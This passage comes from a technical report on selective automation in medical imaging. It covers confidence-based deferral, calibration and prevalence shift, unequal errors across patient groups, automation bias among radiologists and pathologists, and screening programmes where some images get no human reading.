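Releasing only the most confident quarter of the answers raised accuracy from 68.3% to 85.2%. Specificity in that quarter was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61.1%. The published rates imply roughly these numbers of images:

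| Most confident quarter | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the image | 321 | 14 | 335 |
| Software clears the image | 204 | 938 | 1,142 |
| Total | 525 | 952 | 1,477 |

Accuracy is high on the images the software does not defer because most of them are normal and it is right about nearly all of those. But it misses 204 of the 525 abnormal ones. About 18% of the images it confidently cleared were abnormal, although Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that deferral reliably picks out normal images. The 204 missed images are about 8% of all the abnormal images in the test, and even perfect experts could not have caught them because they would never have seen them.

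Deferral did help with some of the hardest findings. Uncertainty was highest for mild ulcerative colitis, where the bowel lining looks only slightly different from normal, so many of these images would have gone to an expert.

The fall in performance probably overstates the effect of new equipment, because the networks had few training images and image size may correlate with the device or the body part shown. The data still show that a test on randomly split images can hide a serious problem.

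### Slides from other hospitals

In pathology, software can still rank images well when the slides come from a different hospital, but need a new threshold there. *PRISM* (2026) reports on eight networks trained at one hospital and tested at another on small tiles cut from slides, for 20 combinations of hospitals. Given one tile with cancer and one without, the weakest network ranked the pair correctly 88.5% of the time on average and the strongest 99.6%.

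The accuracy of the networks' probabilities was less stable and depended more on the hospital that received the software than on the one that supplied the training slides. The spread in average calibration error was about twice as large between receiving hospitals as between training hospitals (0.043 and 0.020). A laboratory therefore can't assume that a confidence threshold will work just because the software came from a good hospital. Finding cancer in a tile is probably easier than telling a HER2 score of 1+ from 2+, so HER2 software might not transfer as well.

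*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) reports another fairly encouraging result for software that outlines blood vessels in the retina. The outlines were less accurate on images from two other datasets, but the uncertainty estimate was still higher for a wrong pixel than for a correct one more than 83% of the time.

### A second model as a check

If the software's own confidence is unreliable, a hospital could run a second model and defer every case where the two disagree. This works best if the models make different mistakes. If each fails on 29% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail on about 8%. If they fail on the same patients, both fail on 29%, and the second model adds little.

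Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) found something close to the second situation in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*. They trained three networks of very different design to outline liver tumours on CT scans from the same 103 patients, then tested them on 133 patients from two other collections. The score for each patient was the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

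The three networks did well and badly on largely the same patients, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 between their scores. Switching from a convolutional to a state-space design increased disagreement barely more than retraining the same design on a different part of the data. Averaging the networks' outputs never beat the best single network.

The main reason was tumour size. Patients with less than 5 ml of tumour made up 2% of the training group but 31% of the larger test group, and the networks failed completely on 61–76% of them. A model trained on other patients, or a different kind of test, would be a better check than another network design trained on the same scans.

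Two models that fail on the same patient can still give different answers, in which case comparing them would expose the error. In one scan with a very small tumour, two of the networks marked nothing and the third, a transformer, marked healthy liver. Comparing either of the first two with the transformer would have exposed the error, but comparing them with each other would not. However, the transformer also marked an average of 37 false spots per patient in the larger group, so using it as a check would send many patients to an expert unnecessarily.

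Deferral by confidence did work for the convolutional network. On the 118 patients in the larger test group, sending the least confident 30% to an expert reduced complete failures from 28.8% of all patients to 7.2% of those remaining. Much of that gain came from deferring the 22 scans on which the network had marked no tumour. Every patient in the test had a tumour, so an empty outline was always wrong. In a hospital where many patients have no tumour, an empty outline is often correct, and deferring every scan with an empty outline would take much more expert time.

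The transformer was more dangerous than the other two networks. On the patients where it failed completely, its highest probability averaged about 0.98, compared with 0.41–0.46 for the others. In one scan it marked the spleen as a liver tumour with a probability of 0.999. Its threshold also didn't transfer between test groups, as a setting that released 70% of cases in the smaller group released only 41% in the larger one.

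### When a disease becomes rarer or more common

A threshold can fail even if the images look the same. Suppose a rule releases a positive result for 60% of patients with a disease and 2% of those without it. It also releases a negative result for 60% of patients without the disease and 2% of those with it. Everyone else goes to an expert. The table applies this invented rule to 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

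| | Half of patients have the disease | 5% of patients have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positive results released | 300 | 30 |
| False positives released | 10 | 19 |
| Share of released positives that are wrong | 3% | 39% |
| Correct negative results released | 300 | 570 |
| Missed disease among released results | 10 | 1 |
| Coverage | 62% | 62% |
| Selective risk | 3.2% | 3.2% |

At the second hospital, a released negative result is less likely to be wrong than at the first, but a released positive result is wrong 39% of the time. Coverage and selective risk are the same at both hospitals because the invented rates are symmetrical, so a hospital that tracked only those two numbers would not notice the difference. If patients with a positive result were given a drug, more than a third of those treated would not need it.

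The probabilities can be corrected if the hospital knows how common the disease is:

new odds = old odds × (local odds of disease ÷ odds of disease in the development data)

A probability of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If half of the patients in the development data had the disease and 5% of the local patients do, the new odds are 9 × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.47. That is a probability of 32%, so a result that seemed safe to release should go to an expert.

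In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of changed category frequencies on 30 medical image tasks. They adjusted their networks on data with equal numbers in each category, then tested them on mixtures where one category was up to ten times as common as another. The probabilities became less accurate as the mixtures became more unequal, and cut-offs tuned on the original mixture no longer worked well. Recalibrating with the new frequencies kept the probabilities accurate and reduced the average penalty assigned to wrong decisions by 25%. This required only an estimate of the local frequencies, not newly labelled images. Only one of 53 earlier papers that used the same data had mentioned recalibration.

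This correction assumes that the disease looks the same in both places. A screening programme finds earlier and subtler disease than a specialist clinic, so the disease would differ in appearance as well as frequency. Godau and colleagues made their mixtures by resampling images from the same collections, so their experiment did not include this difference in appearance.

Testing mostly healthy people can also make poor software look safe. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight freely available vision-language models whether brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were. In healthy volunteers, one model was wrong only 4% of the time, so it met a 5% error target without deferring any cases. In patients treated for brain tumours, the same model missed 58% of the abnormal images. No confidence threshold reduced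 any model's error rate to 5% among those patients, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold.

For rare diseases, the software may get too few cases right for any deferral rule to make its remaining answers accurate. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest possible accuracy on those answers as *p*/*c*, where *p* is the share of all cases the software gets right and *c* is the coverage, the share it answers. The paper tested language models on written lists of patients' findings, not images. The best of eight small models named the right disease first in 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, so at 10% coverage even a perfect confidence measure could not have raised its accuracy above 46%. By the same formula, the HER2 software tested by Shen and colleagues, which was right on 80.8% of cores, could not reach 95% accuracy at a coverage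 above 85%.

### Unequal errors between groups of patients

Deferral can raise average accuracy without raising it for every group of patients. Jones and colleagues explained why using each case's margin, which is the software's confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. A deferral rule withholds cases with margins near zero. Raising the confidence threshold improves accuracy for a group if it removes that group's wrong answers at a higher rate than its right ones, and reduces accuracy if the reverse is true.

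The figures below assume that each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1, 0.25 or −0.25, and that the software releases answers with a confidence of at least 1.

| Group | Accuracy over all cases | Accuracy among released cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 96% |
| B | 60% | 68% |
| C | 40% | 32% |

Group B benefits less than group A, so the gap between them grows from 24 to 28 percentage points. Group C does worse than before, because many of the most confident answers for that group are wrong. If group C is small, the average still improves, which hides the harm to group C.

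Jones and colleagues found this pattern in five datasets, only one of them medical. In a test on pairs of sentences, deferring half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell as the software deferred more cases. When the researchers trained the networks to be about equally accurate in every group before deferral, deferral improved accuracy in every group. Training them this way requires knowing which group each patient in the training data belongs to.

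A later medical test complicates that remedy. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, tested skin-lesion software on patients aged 60 or over and on younger patients. For an ordinary network, the accuracy gap between the age groups shrank as they removed uncertain cases. A network trained on equal numbers from both groups started with a smaller gap, but the gap grew as they removed uncertain cases. A hospital therefore has to compare groups at the coverage it plans to use, not only at full coverage.

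A shared threshold can treat groups differently even if the software ranks patients equally well in each. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that recorded race. No model showed a statistically significant difference between racial groups in how well it ranked images. But at the shared threshold, false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, they differed significantly in 54 models, by a median of 6 per 100.

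This happens when one group's scores are higher overall. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, so a rule that clears low-risk patients could miss more disease in that group. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining the model, though they did not study deferral.

There is less evidence from pathology. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, a 2025 preprint, describes software for lung cancer slides designed to give less certain predictions for unfamiliar tissue and to leave out ambiguous parts of the slide. Compared with a standard network, it reduced the accuracy gap between racial groups by 38% on slides from the original collection and 78% on slides from an outside one. The test sets are small, with 89 and 84 cases in the 2026 version of the study, so a few slides in one group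 could change these percentages a lot. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks do not test fairness and deferral together.

### What the safeguards can catch

Some software includes a detector that compares each new image with the training images and defers those that differ too much. This can help with a new stain or with rare tissue, which the conformal method of Olsson and colleagues usually flagged. But a detector is unlikely to flag an image of a patient with fluid and no chest tube, or a photograph of faint redness, because such images are ordinary. It may also miss a small liver tumour, since the rest of the scan looks normal.

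Image-quality checks can catch blurred or badly stained slides before the software scores them. They help less with good images from unfamiliar equipment. In the endoscopy study, a rule that accepted only images of the size used in training would have prevented every released error on the new images, but only by sending all 5,909 to an expert.

Recalibration on local cases corrects the probabilities. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues divided the networks' log-odds by about 3, a number they estimated from labelled images of the new sizes. This lowered a stated confidence of 95% to about 73%, and the average calibration error from 0.17 to 0.04. But it did not change the order of the cases, so the most confident quarter would contain the same 204 missed abnormalities. Recalibration prevents errors only if the hospital keeps a fixed confidence threshold and accepts sending more cases to experts.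 It works better when the ranking is still good, as it was for the strongest networks in *PRISM*. The skin software tested by Ianni and colleagues came close to its stricter accuracy targets after a local adjustment.

Random expert review of released scores can reveal errors that none of these measures would flag. It prevents few errors directly, since checking one in ten of the released brain-scan answers would have found only about two of the 22 errors. Random review is mainly useful for showing when the error rate has risen. In the endoscopy study, a random sample of 50 answers from the most confident quarter would contain about seven errors, enough to alarm a department. However, a small sample could easily miss a rise from 1% to 2%.

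Monitoring only the software's outputs takes less work but is less certain. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains that a direct test for a change in disease frequency needs true labels from before and after the change. Some methods estimate the new frequency from unlabelled cases, but they rely on their own assumptions.

The reviewers also need a way to find the right answer. An expert who checks for redness in the same photograph where the original annotators missed it may miss it too. Examining the patient, or using a laboratory test where one exists, would be a better check.

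## How experts perform when they check every score or only the hard cases

The third premise of the case for selective automation is that experts score the cases they receive better than the software does, under the conditions that selective automation creates. A hospital that doubts this can have an expert check every score instead, but experiments show that experts often miss incorrect scores.

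### AIM-NASH: a pathologist reviews every score

In metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly NASH), fat builds up in the liver and leads to inflammation and scarring. Drug trials use biopsies to decide who can join and whether the drug has worked. A pathologist scores four features of each biopsy: fat (0–3), inflammation (0–3), ballooning (swelling of damaged liver cells, 0–2), and fibrosis (scarring, 0–4). AIM-NASH, software from PathAI, proposes all four scores.

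The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) supports using AIM-NASH in trials to assist a single pathologist, instead of the panel that trials commonly use. In December 2025, the FDA (2025) also qualified AIM-NASH, the first AI tool it has qualified for drug development. Both decisions concern drug trials, not ordinary patient care, and both require a pathologist to accept or reject the scores.

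In the European workflow, however, the software's score stands if the pathologist's own score is within one point of it. If the scores differ by two points, a second pathologist reviews the slide, and if the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one's score is final. PathAI designed the rule to reduce the influence of individual habits. But ballooning is scored only 0, 1 or 2, so a pathologist's score can never be two points away from a software score of 1.

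The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three completed drug trials. Two expert pathologists set the reference standard for each biopsy, and a third settled disagreements. Eight pathologists scored the biopsies without the software, with at least three readings per biopsy. Six pathologists reviewed the software's scores, with one final reading per biopsy. The table gives each group's agreement with the reference standard as a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large differences more than small ones.

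| Feature | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

The software clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning, but the pathologists added almost nothing to the software. They differed from it by two points in only 0.27% of cases for fat (about 4 biopsies) and 1.83% for fibrosis (about 26). They differed by one point in 15–22% of cases, depending on the feature, but the rule kept the software's score each time.

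This is therefore good evidence for the software but weak evidence for human checking. The pathologists may have been alert, but the rule gave them little power to change anything. The one-point disagreements also matter. One of the main endpoints in a phase 3 trial of the MASH drug resmetirom was an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage, so a one-point error can decide whether a patient counts as having responded.

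The rule also explains much of the pathologists' impressive consistency when they used the software. On fewer than 80 slides that several of them reviewed this way, pairs of pathologists had a kappa of at least 0.906 for every feature. Without the software, their kappas for fibrosis ranged from 0.091 to 0.735. Under the rule, if the software scores fibrosis as 3, pathologists who would have scored it 2 and 4 both sign off on a 3. Consistent scores are valuable in a trial, but they don't show that two people reached the same view independently.

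Seeing the software's scores may also have influenced the pathologists. In an earlier test on other biopsies, pairs of unaided pathologists gave the same score 45% of the time for inflammation and 70% for fat. In the main study, pathologists agreed exactly with the software on roughly 76–85% of cases. The software's scores may tend to fall in the middle of the range of expert opinion, where more pathologists can agree with them, or seeing a score may lead pathologists to score closer to it. The study was not designed to separate these explanations, but other experiments have tested the second one.

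### When experts follow wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better. To measure it, researchers can show readers suggestions that they know to be wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists put in the right category:

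| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was correct and when it was wrong, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The review also warns against applying them directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. Still, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, which is poor for people whose job is to catch errors.

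Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a 2025 study in which nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. The AI had wrongly marked some harmless features. Without AI, inexperienced readers judged these features unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but with the false marks they did so in only 7. Very experienced readers judged them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both times.

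Difficult cases seem to increase the effect. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a 2020 study of liver cancer, compared pathologists' accuracy with and without a model's prediction:

| Cases | Unaided | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 92% | 98% | 65% |
| Hardest | 76% | 95% | 31% |

Part of the fall may come from the slides themselves, because slides that mislead a model may also mislead pathologists. The unaided figures cover all slides of each difficulty, not just the ones the model got wrong. But a fall from 76% to 31% is large, and it is a reason not to show experts the software's score on deferred cases, where the score is most likely to be wrong and experts may rely on it most.

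Time pressure can worsen the errors experts make when AI advice misleads them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Each time, the experts worked under time pressure on half of the images. The AI improved their estimates overall, but at a rate of about 7%, it led experts to abandon a correct estimate for a worse one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

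Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, which is the pull of a number that a person has already seen. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist's first estimate is 40%, the AI's estimate is 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the AI's estimate has a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the pathologist's first estimate, and more influence under time pressure.

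If the AI and the expert are equally accurate and make independent errors, averaging their estimates will usually improve the result. But when the true value is 40% and the AI estimates 60%, an expert who would have been right ends up off by 10 percentage points after averaging. An expert can therefore benefit from the AI on average and still be a poor check on its mistakes. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, but experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence doesn't show that the review is working.

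An AI's false negative can also affect where a radiologist looks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The radiologists were less likely to look directly at the cancers and spent less time looking at them.

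Checking only the recorded scores may miss some of the harm from wrong AI estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, the AI sometimes gave trainee radiologists a wrong estimate of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that the trainees still categorized correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. An audit that compared only the categories would have counted these cases as correct.

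### When second readers distrust the software

Experts can also reject the software's answer when it is right. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. An AI or one of five radiologists read each mammogram first. Another radiologist then saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. In a random half of the cases, the second reader knew whether the first was an AI or a person.

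| First reader | Sensitivity: first reading | Sensitivity: final decision | Specificity: first reading | Specificity: final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

(The first-reading figures for radiologists are averages over the five.)

The second radiologists removed many of the AI's false alarms. After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. Second radiologists also corrected a larger share of errors when they knew who the first reader was (19.1% versus 13.6%).

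But the review added much less sensitivity after an AI reading than after a human one. One reason is that the second radiologists dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a human had marked. The AI produced many false alarms, and a radiologist who has just rejected several may be too quick to reject the next mark. The exact size of the difference is uncertain, though, because so few cancers were missed.

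These results look like the opposite of what Dratsch and colleagues found, but the readers were prepared differently. Dratsch and colleagues first showed their readers 10 correct suggestions, while Sossavi and colleagues gave the second radiologists a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes before they started. People's trust in software seems to depend on what they have seen and heard about it, and can be too high or too low for a given case.

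### Why software and people find the same cases hard

Under selective automation, the deferral rule picks out the doubtful cases, so the expert doesn't have to search hundreds of correct scores for errors. But the expert may also be unsure how to score those cases.

In HER2 scoring, for example, software did worst on 1+ tumours in the meta-analysis by Albuquerque and colleagues. Pathologists also often disagree about faint staining at this end of the scale.

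Some of this overlap is unavoidable. A faint stain gives a person and a program the same weak evidence, and a tumour near the 10% cut-off is hard for both to classify. The software is also trained on human scores. If pathologists label similar slides 0 on one day and 1+ on another, the network's predictions for such slides become uncertain, and the deferral rule sends them back to the pathologists whose inconsistent labels caused the uncertainty.

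Other cases are hard only for the software. A pathologist may easily recognise a tissue fold of a kind that was absent from the network's training data. Deferring that slide is worthwhile, but deferring one that is borderline between 0 and 1+ may just replace one debatable score with another.

The AIM-NASH results suggest that an expert can be the wrong choice for a hard judgement. Unaided pathologists agreed least with the reference panel on inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which the software did better than they did. PathAI trained its scoring model on the scores of 10 pathologists and corrected for each one's tendency to score high or low, so its output may be closer to a group's view than to any one person's. Sending difficult ballooning scores to a single pathologist might therefore reduce agreement with the panel. Sending them to a panel would make more sense, but would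 cost far more.

### What changes when the easy cases disappear

Disease prevalence also differs between a list of deferred cases and an ordinary list. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that AI triage may cause radiologists to unconsciously change how suspicious an image must look before they flag it.

Some change would be right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and software releases results for 700 low-risk patients, including 2 with the disease. The expert receives the other 300, of whom 48 have it, so the disease is present in 16% of the expert's cases instead of 5%. Suppose also that an image shows a feature that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it.

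| List | Patients with the disease | Odds before seeing the feature | Odds after seeing it | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5% | 0.053 | 0.21 | 17% |
| Deferred patients | 16% | 0.19 | 0.76 | 43% |

(This assumes that the feature is equally informative in both lists.)

The same image is therefore more likely to show disease if it appears on the second list. Experts will miss disease if they don't adjust for this, and will raise false alarms if they adjust too far. Deferral by uncertainty makes the right adjustment harder to judge, because the software also releases the obvious positive cases without expert review. Disease could then be more or less common on the deferred list than on the original one, and the expert won't know which unless the hospital measures it.

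The remaining cases also take longer. In a hypothetical laboratory, 70 of every 100 slides are easy and take one minute each, and the other 30 take five minutes each, so a pathologist needs 220 minutes to read them all. If the software releases the easy slides, coverage is 70%, but the pathologist still needs 150 minutes, a saving of only 32%. A manager who budgets for the old average of 2.2 minutes per slide will allow only 66 minutes for that work. This would create the kind of time pressure under which Rosbach and colleagues found that experts made larger errors when they followed the AI.

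Such difficulties already appear in prostate pathology, where Chatrian and colleagues found that cases needing an extra stain took almost twice as long as others. There is less evidence on fatigue. Easy slides may give pathologists a rest between hard ones or dull their attention, but none of the experiments described here compared lists of all cases with lists of only hard ones over a full working day.

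The effects of lost practice would take longer to appear. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a 2026 review about cancer that spreads along nerves, argues that pathologists may get worse at subtle cases if AI does the routine screening, and so become less able to notice the AI's errors. This is plausible, since people learn to recognize faint abnormalities partly by seeing many normal slides, but the review presents it as a concern, not a measured effect.

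The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

This study was observational, so it can show that detection fell after the doctors began using AI, but not that AI caused the fall. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have become busier. A stronger design would randomly assign doctors or centres to use AI and later test everyone without it. The doctors also still performed every examination themselves, with AI assisting. Selective automation would take routine cases away from the experts,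 which might affect their skill more, or less if they got more practice at hard cases.

### What the expert knows about a deferred case

Most simulations of deferral assume that experts read a deferred case just as they would without the software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and each condition is treated differently.

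Every clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. A random half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, including wrong ones. The others saw "the model **defers** to you" in place of the wrong predictions. To imitate an imperfect deferral rule, the researchers also withheld a few correct predictions, about 11% of those withheld. The results below are for the conditions where the rule would withhold the prediction.

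| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment and did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed almost all of the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition. They may still have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or the predictions they could see may have drawn their attention to the other conditions.

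Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so a poor deferral rule cannot explain the result. However, participants always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with later cases. The cases were also written descriptions in an online survey rather than real patients. Even so, the rise in missed treatment is a serious problem for the deferral studies that reused old expert readings, including those on retinal photographs and mammograms.

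Experience with decision-support software might help. Among clinicians who had used it before, the rate of missed treatment was 2 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among those who had not. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to test this difference.

The results of an earlier experiment were more favourable to deferral. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. The AI had deferred all 80 photographs. For each one, participants saw the AI's prediction, a message that it had deferred, both, or neither. They did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction.

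Knowing that a photograph is difficult may lead people to look harder, and without a prediction they have nothing to anchor on. This supports hiding the software's score, but wildlife photographs differ from medical images in the consequences of a mistake and in who does the work. The format of the task may matter too. Bondi and colleagues asked one question per photograph, so people could not contrast the message with other answers on the same screen. Jabbour and colleagues, by contrast, showed some predictions and withheld others for the same patient.

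Scoring a HER2 slide is closer to the wildlife task because it involves a single score, while a liver biopsy, with four scores, is closer to the hospital task. If software released three of the liver scores and deferred the one for ballooning, a pathologist might take the missing score as a sign that there was little ballooning. A laboratory could test for this by having pathologists score the same slides with all four of the software's scores hidden.

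In the chest X-ray study by Sun and colleagues, the most accurate arrangement sometimes involved showing radiologists the software's answer, so hiding the score isn't always best. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a new mammography system that takes a middle course. It marks each AI result as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement in uncertain cases. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI, with no significant difference in specificity. These conference results are encouraging, but they cover all cases together, so they don't show whether radiologists did better or worse on the uncertain ones, which matters most for deferral.

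### Blind reading, second readers and added easy cases

The simplest protection against anchoring is for experts to record their own score before they see the software's. A hospital that has experts check every case can then count how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one, as Rosbach and colleagues did. However, the software saves almost no time if a pathologist scores every slide independently, though it may improve accuracy.

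Blind reading takes less work under selective automation because it applies only to the deferred cases. Experts score these without seeing the software's score. Hiding from them that the software deferred a case is harder, since every slide on their list was deferred.

Adding some easy cases to the list would hide which slides the software had found difficult, bring the mix of scores closer to normal, and give the pathologist some practice with routine work. The added cases could also serve as the random check on released scores described in the previous section. In the invented laboratory, adding 30 easy slides would increase the pathologist's time from 150 to 180 minutes and reduce the saving from 32% to 18%. None of the experiments above tested whether adding easy cases prevents errors. Bondi and colleagues found that people did better when they knew that the AI had deferred, so hiding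 this could worsen performance.

A second reader is the most familiar remedy. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the second radiologist found the cancer in 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it, but dismissed it in 13 readings where the first reader had found it. The second radiologist could see the first reader's marks. Two people who read independently and then discuss their differences, as the retina specialists did in the study by Krause and colleagues, might keep more of the benefit.

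But double reading takes a lot of time when it falls on the slowest cases. Two pathologists would need 300 minutes for the 30 hard slides in the invented laboratory, more than the 220 minutes that one pathologist needs to read all 100. Selective automation would then take more expert time than using no software, unless those slides already get a second opinion. Reserving the second reading for cases near a cut-off, where a wrong score does the most harm, would take less time.

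In a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing experts who check software how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reaches its answers, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. The first two measures might have helped the radiologists in his experiment. Accountability alone seems a weaker protection, because a pathologist can be legally responsible for a score and still have no reason to suspect that it is wrong.

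### Sharing the deferred cases

A rule that always picks the most accurate expert could give one person most of the difficult work. Suppose one pathologist misreads 5% of deferred slides and a colleague misreads 8%. If the first reads all 100 slides, the expected number of errors is 5, or 10 if the workload raises that pathologist's error rate to 10%. Sharing the slides equally would give 6.5 errors if both kept their usual rates, so sharing is better only if overwork would push the first pathologist's error rate above 6.5%.

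Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) developed a training method that lets a hospital limit the share of cases sent to each expert and to the software. AlphaGalileo's *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy* describes a test on images of colon tissue that three pathologists had sorted into normal, precancerous and cancerous. The method stayed accurate when 70% of the pathologists' labels were missing from the training data. This is useful because few hospitals can ask every pathologist to label thousands of images. Zhan's glaucoma system used a penalty instead of a set limit.

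To choose the limits, the hospital needs to know how quickly its own experts' accuracy falls as their lists get longer. Carneiro mentions a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. Those were ordinary cases, and the safe daily number is probably lower for deferred cases, which are harder. A limit on reading time would account for this better than a limit on the number of cases.

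## Screening programmes in which some images get no human reading

The fourth premise of the case for selective automation is that errors in the released scores are rare and mild enough to go unreviewed. Ordinary use provides little evidence on this, because nobody rechecks the released images and a mistake may come to light only when the patient falls ill. Several screening programmes provide better evidence, because people also read the images that software would have set aside, so researchers could count what the software missed.

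The programmes that leave images unread all use the low-risk rule, so people still examine everyone whom the software does not clear.

### Cervical smears

The practice is older than deep learning. In May 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine that examines cervical smears for cancer and precancerous changes. Under the approval, set out in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, the machine may mark up to 25% of slides as needing no further review. It must also select at least 15% of slides for a second manual review, and it is not intended for slides that a laboratory classes as high-risk. In the supporting study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, the machine reduced both false negatives and false positives, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. That result covers the whole process, including the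 slides that people read.

In *MAVARIC*, a later British trial, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) studied smears from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. The laboratory read 48,271 of the slides twice, once in the ordinary way and once with an automated system, and acted on the worse result. One of the two automated systems, the BD FocalPoint, also ranked its slides by how suspicious they looked and marked the least suspicious "no further review". A person read these slides anyway, and the researchers analysed their results separately, so the trial shows what the laboratory would have missed by leaving them unread.

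The table counts moderate or severe precancerous changes and cancers, which doctors call CIN2+ and normally treat.

| | All slides | Routine screening slides only |
|---|---|---|
| Slides ranked | 20,882 | 17,231 |
| Marked "no further review" | 4,569 (22%) | 3,740 (22%) |
| CIN2+ found in the whole group | 321 | 222 |
| CIN2+ among the slides marked "no further review" | 10 (3.1%) | 2 (0.9%) |
| CIN2+ expected if the machine had chosen at random | about 70 | about 48 |

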